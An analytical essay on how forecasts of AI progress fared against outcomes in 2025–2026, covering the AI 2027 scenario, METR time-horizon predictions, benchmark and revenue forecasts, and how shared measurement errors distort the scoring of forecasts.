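In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their AI 2027 scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. For each quantity, they estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means progress was as fast as predicted and 0.5 means it was half as fast. For example, they predicted that OpenAI's valuation would reach $500 billion two months after the scenario was published, but it took six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

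Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure in February was about 65%. They averaged within each category first so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, wouldn't dominate. The median of the 15 separate predictions was higher, at 84%. They raised the overall figure to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90%.

In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress continues at a constant fraction of the predicted pace, that date is too early by the following amounts.

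| Estimate | Share of predicted pace | Superhuman coder predicted too early by |
|---|---|---|
| February, averaged by category | 65% | 12 months |
| February, median of separate predictions | 84% | 4 months |
| July | 75% | 8 months |
| August | 70–90% | 3 to 10 months |

Measurement problems affected several of the grades. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best model scored 74.5%, but faulty tests in the benchmark were holding scores down. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the forecasting group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. The forecast was therefore either almost exactly right or much too fast, depending on which curve is used for the comparison.

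The grade for uplift was very low, mostly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of 2025. A METR study published after the scenario found that AI was slowing programmers down. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project wrote that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the beginning of that year. One of the scenario's authors explained on the blog Second Thoughts that they had mainly revised the level of uplift, not its rate of growth. Overestimating the starting level can therefore make a forecast look too fast even if growth was as predicted.

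A pace below 100% also doesn't mean that the authors' own best guesses were too early. The scenario describes the course of events they considered most likely, which was faster than their median. At 65% of the predicted pace, a superhuman coder would arrive in about March 2028. That is still nine months before the median date from Lifland's model, December 2028. (Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would make the real date later.)

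### Forecasts for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the record would reach just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up, and gave a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

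Five weeks later, METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.6, a time horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra no longer thought it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress, and now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by then. Cotra also wrote that there was no longer any solid trend showing that full automation of AI research wouldn't happen that year.

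The March judgement relied on a very uncertain measurement. Starting from 12 hours, AI needed only one doubling in ten months to reach 24 hours. If the starting point was instead 5 hours 20 minutes, the lowest of Barry's corrected figures, AI needed 2.2 doublings, or one every four and a half months. That pace is close to the recent trend, so the January forecast would have looked reasonable.

METR's November results put recent models' time horizons at about 40 hours. This is 0.7 doublings above Cotra's January median, so progress was about three months ahead of that forecast, assuming a four-month doubling time. The revised guess of 100 hours, made in March, would require another 1.3 doublings by 31 December, so it may prove less accurate than the January forecast.

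Even this verdict is uncertain, partly because METR estimated the lengths of its new long tasks. A systematic error as large as the one ErnestScribbler tested, a factor of 2.3, would put the true figure at 17 hours or 92 hours, depending on the direction of the error. The outcome also depends on which models METR tests, and METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

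Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at 18 months of forecasts by many kinds of people. Several came from the survey that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The survey asks 339 experts for forecasts every month, and also questions superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) and members of the public. Todd is a member of the panel.

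| Question, for the end of 2026 | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming contests) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours (Todd) | on track in October 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel on the first two questions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to predict events too early, and not by much. Events they expected within six months usually happened within six to 18 months.

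The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Todd published in October, when most of these questions were still more than two months from their deadlines. A forecast that is too low can be shown wrong as soon as AI passes it, but one that is too high can't be shown wrong until the deadline. Scoring early therefore finds more forecasts that were too low than too high, even if the two are equally common. Cotra's scoring in March had the same problem. The grading of *AI 2027* didn't, because the predicted dates had already passed.

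Errors in FrontierMath may explain part of Todd's miss. In the benchmark's first version, 43% of the easier problems contained errors. If no correct answer to those problems could pass, the highest possible score was 57%, and 94% became possible only after Epoch AI had fixed most of them. Todd's forecast of 32% would then correspond to about 56% on a benchmark without errors. That would still have been far too low, but the miss would shrink from 3.5 to 2.5 in log-odds, so the faulty answer key would account for almost a third of it.

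Some people expected faster progress than occurred. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had found some arguments reasonably compelling that could have meant an eight-hour time horizon by then. GPT-5 had just reached 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR measured no horizon above eight hours until February 2026. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast of 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but the best score was 37.2%.

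### Errors that the forecast and the outcome share

These results say little about whether measurement errors make timelines early or late, because most of the questions use the same benchmarks that contain the errors. Suppose METR overstates every horizon by a factor k. If the true horizon is h and doubles every D months, a forecaster who extends METR's trend by m months predicts k × h × 2^(m/D). If the true horizon is then h′, METR reports k × h′. The ratio of forecast to outcome is

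(k × h × 2^(m/D))/(k × h′) = (h × 2^(m/D))/h′

The forecast gets the same score whether the factor k is 1 or 18. The value 18 is the ratio between METR's 40 hours and the horizon implied by OpenAI's records of delegated work. But if the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 18 makes a forecast about real work 17 months too early.

A measurement error that grows steadily can also stay hidden. If an index rises by 14 points a year while ability on tasks that a script can't grade rises by 6, a forecaster who predicts another 14-point rise will be exactly right about the index but may be years too early in predicting when AI will be able to do those tasks.

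Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes on METR's scale. A forecaster in the GPT-4 era could therefore have predicted to the month when time horizons would go from three minutes to 30 and still have greatly overestimated how much models would improve.

The AI Digest survey shows that benchmark forecasts reveal little about timelines. Participants who expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 scored about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later (the small difference was not statistically significant). Epoch AI points out that people can agree about future scores but disagree about what those scores mean. This is why Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, have very different timelines.

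A forecaster may predict an early date because a benchmark is flawed. ForecastBench compares AI forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. The superforecasters' median prediction for when AI would beat this standard was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many of those who gave early dates thought the win would mean little. The human standard is fixed, many questions depend on access to data, and new AI results arrive every two weeks. If a model no better than the superforecasters had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck in each round, it would have a 74% chance of passing at least once in a year. The superforecasters could therefore be right about the date even if AI were no better at forecasting than they are.

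A measurement error that affects both a forecast and its outcome becomes visible when the size of the error changes between the two. A score ceiling hardly affects early scores but holds down later ones, as on SWE-bench Verified. Correcting an answer key can raise scores suddenly, as may have happened on FrontierMath.

Measurement errors also show up when forecasters apply a measurement from one task to another. Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast depended on how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train AI. Cotra took the rate mainly from a study of how much computation developers needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in a retrospective, quoted in a comment on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that Cotra assumed an improvement of 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%.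 At 30%, algorithms take almost nine years to cut the computation needed for training to a tenth, compared with about two years at 200%. Later research found that progress looks much slower on easy tasks like AlexNet's than on hard ones. Using an easy task therefore made the forecast too late, although Cotra had also rounded the rate down.

### Caution and the choice of trend

Forecasts can also predict progress too late because the forecaster is cautious. In early 2025, Todd didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and often chose a value halfway between the fast and slow trends. Todd also treated every percentage point on a benchmark as the same amount of progress, although going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Neither mistake comes from a faulty benchmark, and Todd's forecasts improved once both were corrected.

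The same check works for Cotra's forecast. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would have grown to 16 hours in the year to November 2026 if it had doubled every seven months, or to 39 hours if it had doubled every four. METR reported almost exactly 39 hours. Someone who had trusted the recent four-month trend would have scored almost perfectly without correcting for measurement error, but that score would not have shown whether METR's 40-hour tasks really take people 40 hours.

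The four scorings are also less independent than they seem, because they share several benchmarks and cover much the same period. A faster trend continued during that period, so forecasters who gave weight to the older, slower trend predicted progress too late on many questions at once. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same cautious forecasts would have looked accurate and the bolder ones too early.

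The direction of a forecaster's errors can change within months. Cotra was too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025 and too cautious at the start of 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo lengthened their timelines during 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that AI agents had improved at coding faster than they had expected over the previous three to five months.

### Revenue and adoption

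Forecasting questions about AI revenue and usage don't depend on a benchmark's grader, so they can reveal errors that benchmark questions hide. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest survey) | $30.4 billion |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |
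| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem, 2025 | 2% (AI Digest survey) | 0.6% |

Forecasters underestimated revenue by more than they did most benchmark scores, and only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the result. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the miss came from outdated data and the rest from unexpectedly fast growth. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total had reached about $6.4 billion by December. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, which would have given $22 billion from the correct starting point. At the actual growth rate, each error made the forecast about two and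 a half months late.

Not every revenue forecast was too low. Todd expected the leading companies' revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, but thought in October that this might be too high.

People who predicted benchmark scores well expected only half the revenue that AI companies earned. If better scores had little to do with usefulness, we would expect them to have overestimated revenue, so this is evidence that the progress on benchmarks was real. It is not evidence that AI can work alone, because customers also pay for tools that need constant supervision, and revenue depends on prices and on how many people have heard of a product. Most forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

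The answers to the survey's questions about risk depend on a company's own judgement. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI did so. Epoch AI thinks the forecasters' estimate was low mainly because they underestimated how much AI could help people without expert training.

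Cotra's written predictions for 2026 were harder to score. One was that AI probably wouldn't be able to write from scratch a paper publishable in a top mathematics or computer science journal. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra says she first concluded that this forecast had clearly failed, but then found the case more ambiguous.

A more direct test would use benchmark results to predict how well AI does people's actual work. In OpenAI's records of delegated work, its agents succeeded far less often than METR's results imply. Two of the six models that Hong found to fall short of Epoch AI's standard for employees had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index. On these tests, forecasts based on benchmarks would have been too early, even though revenue forecasts from the same period were too late.
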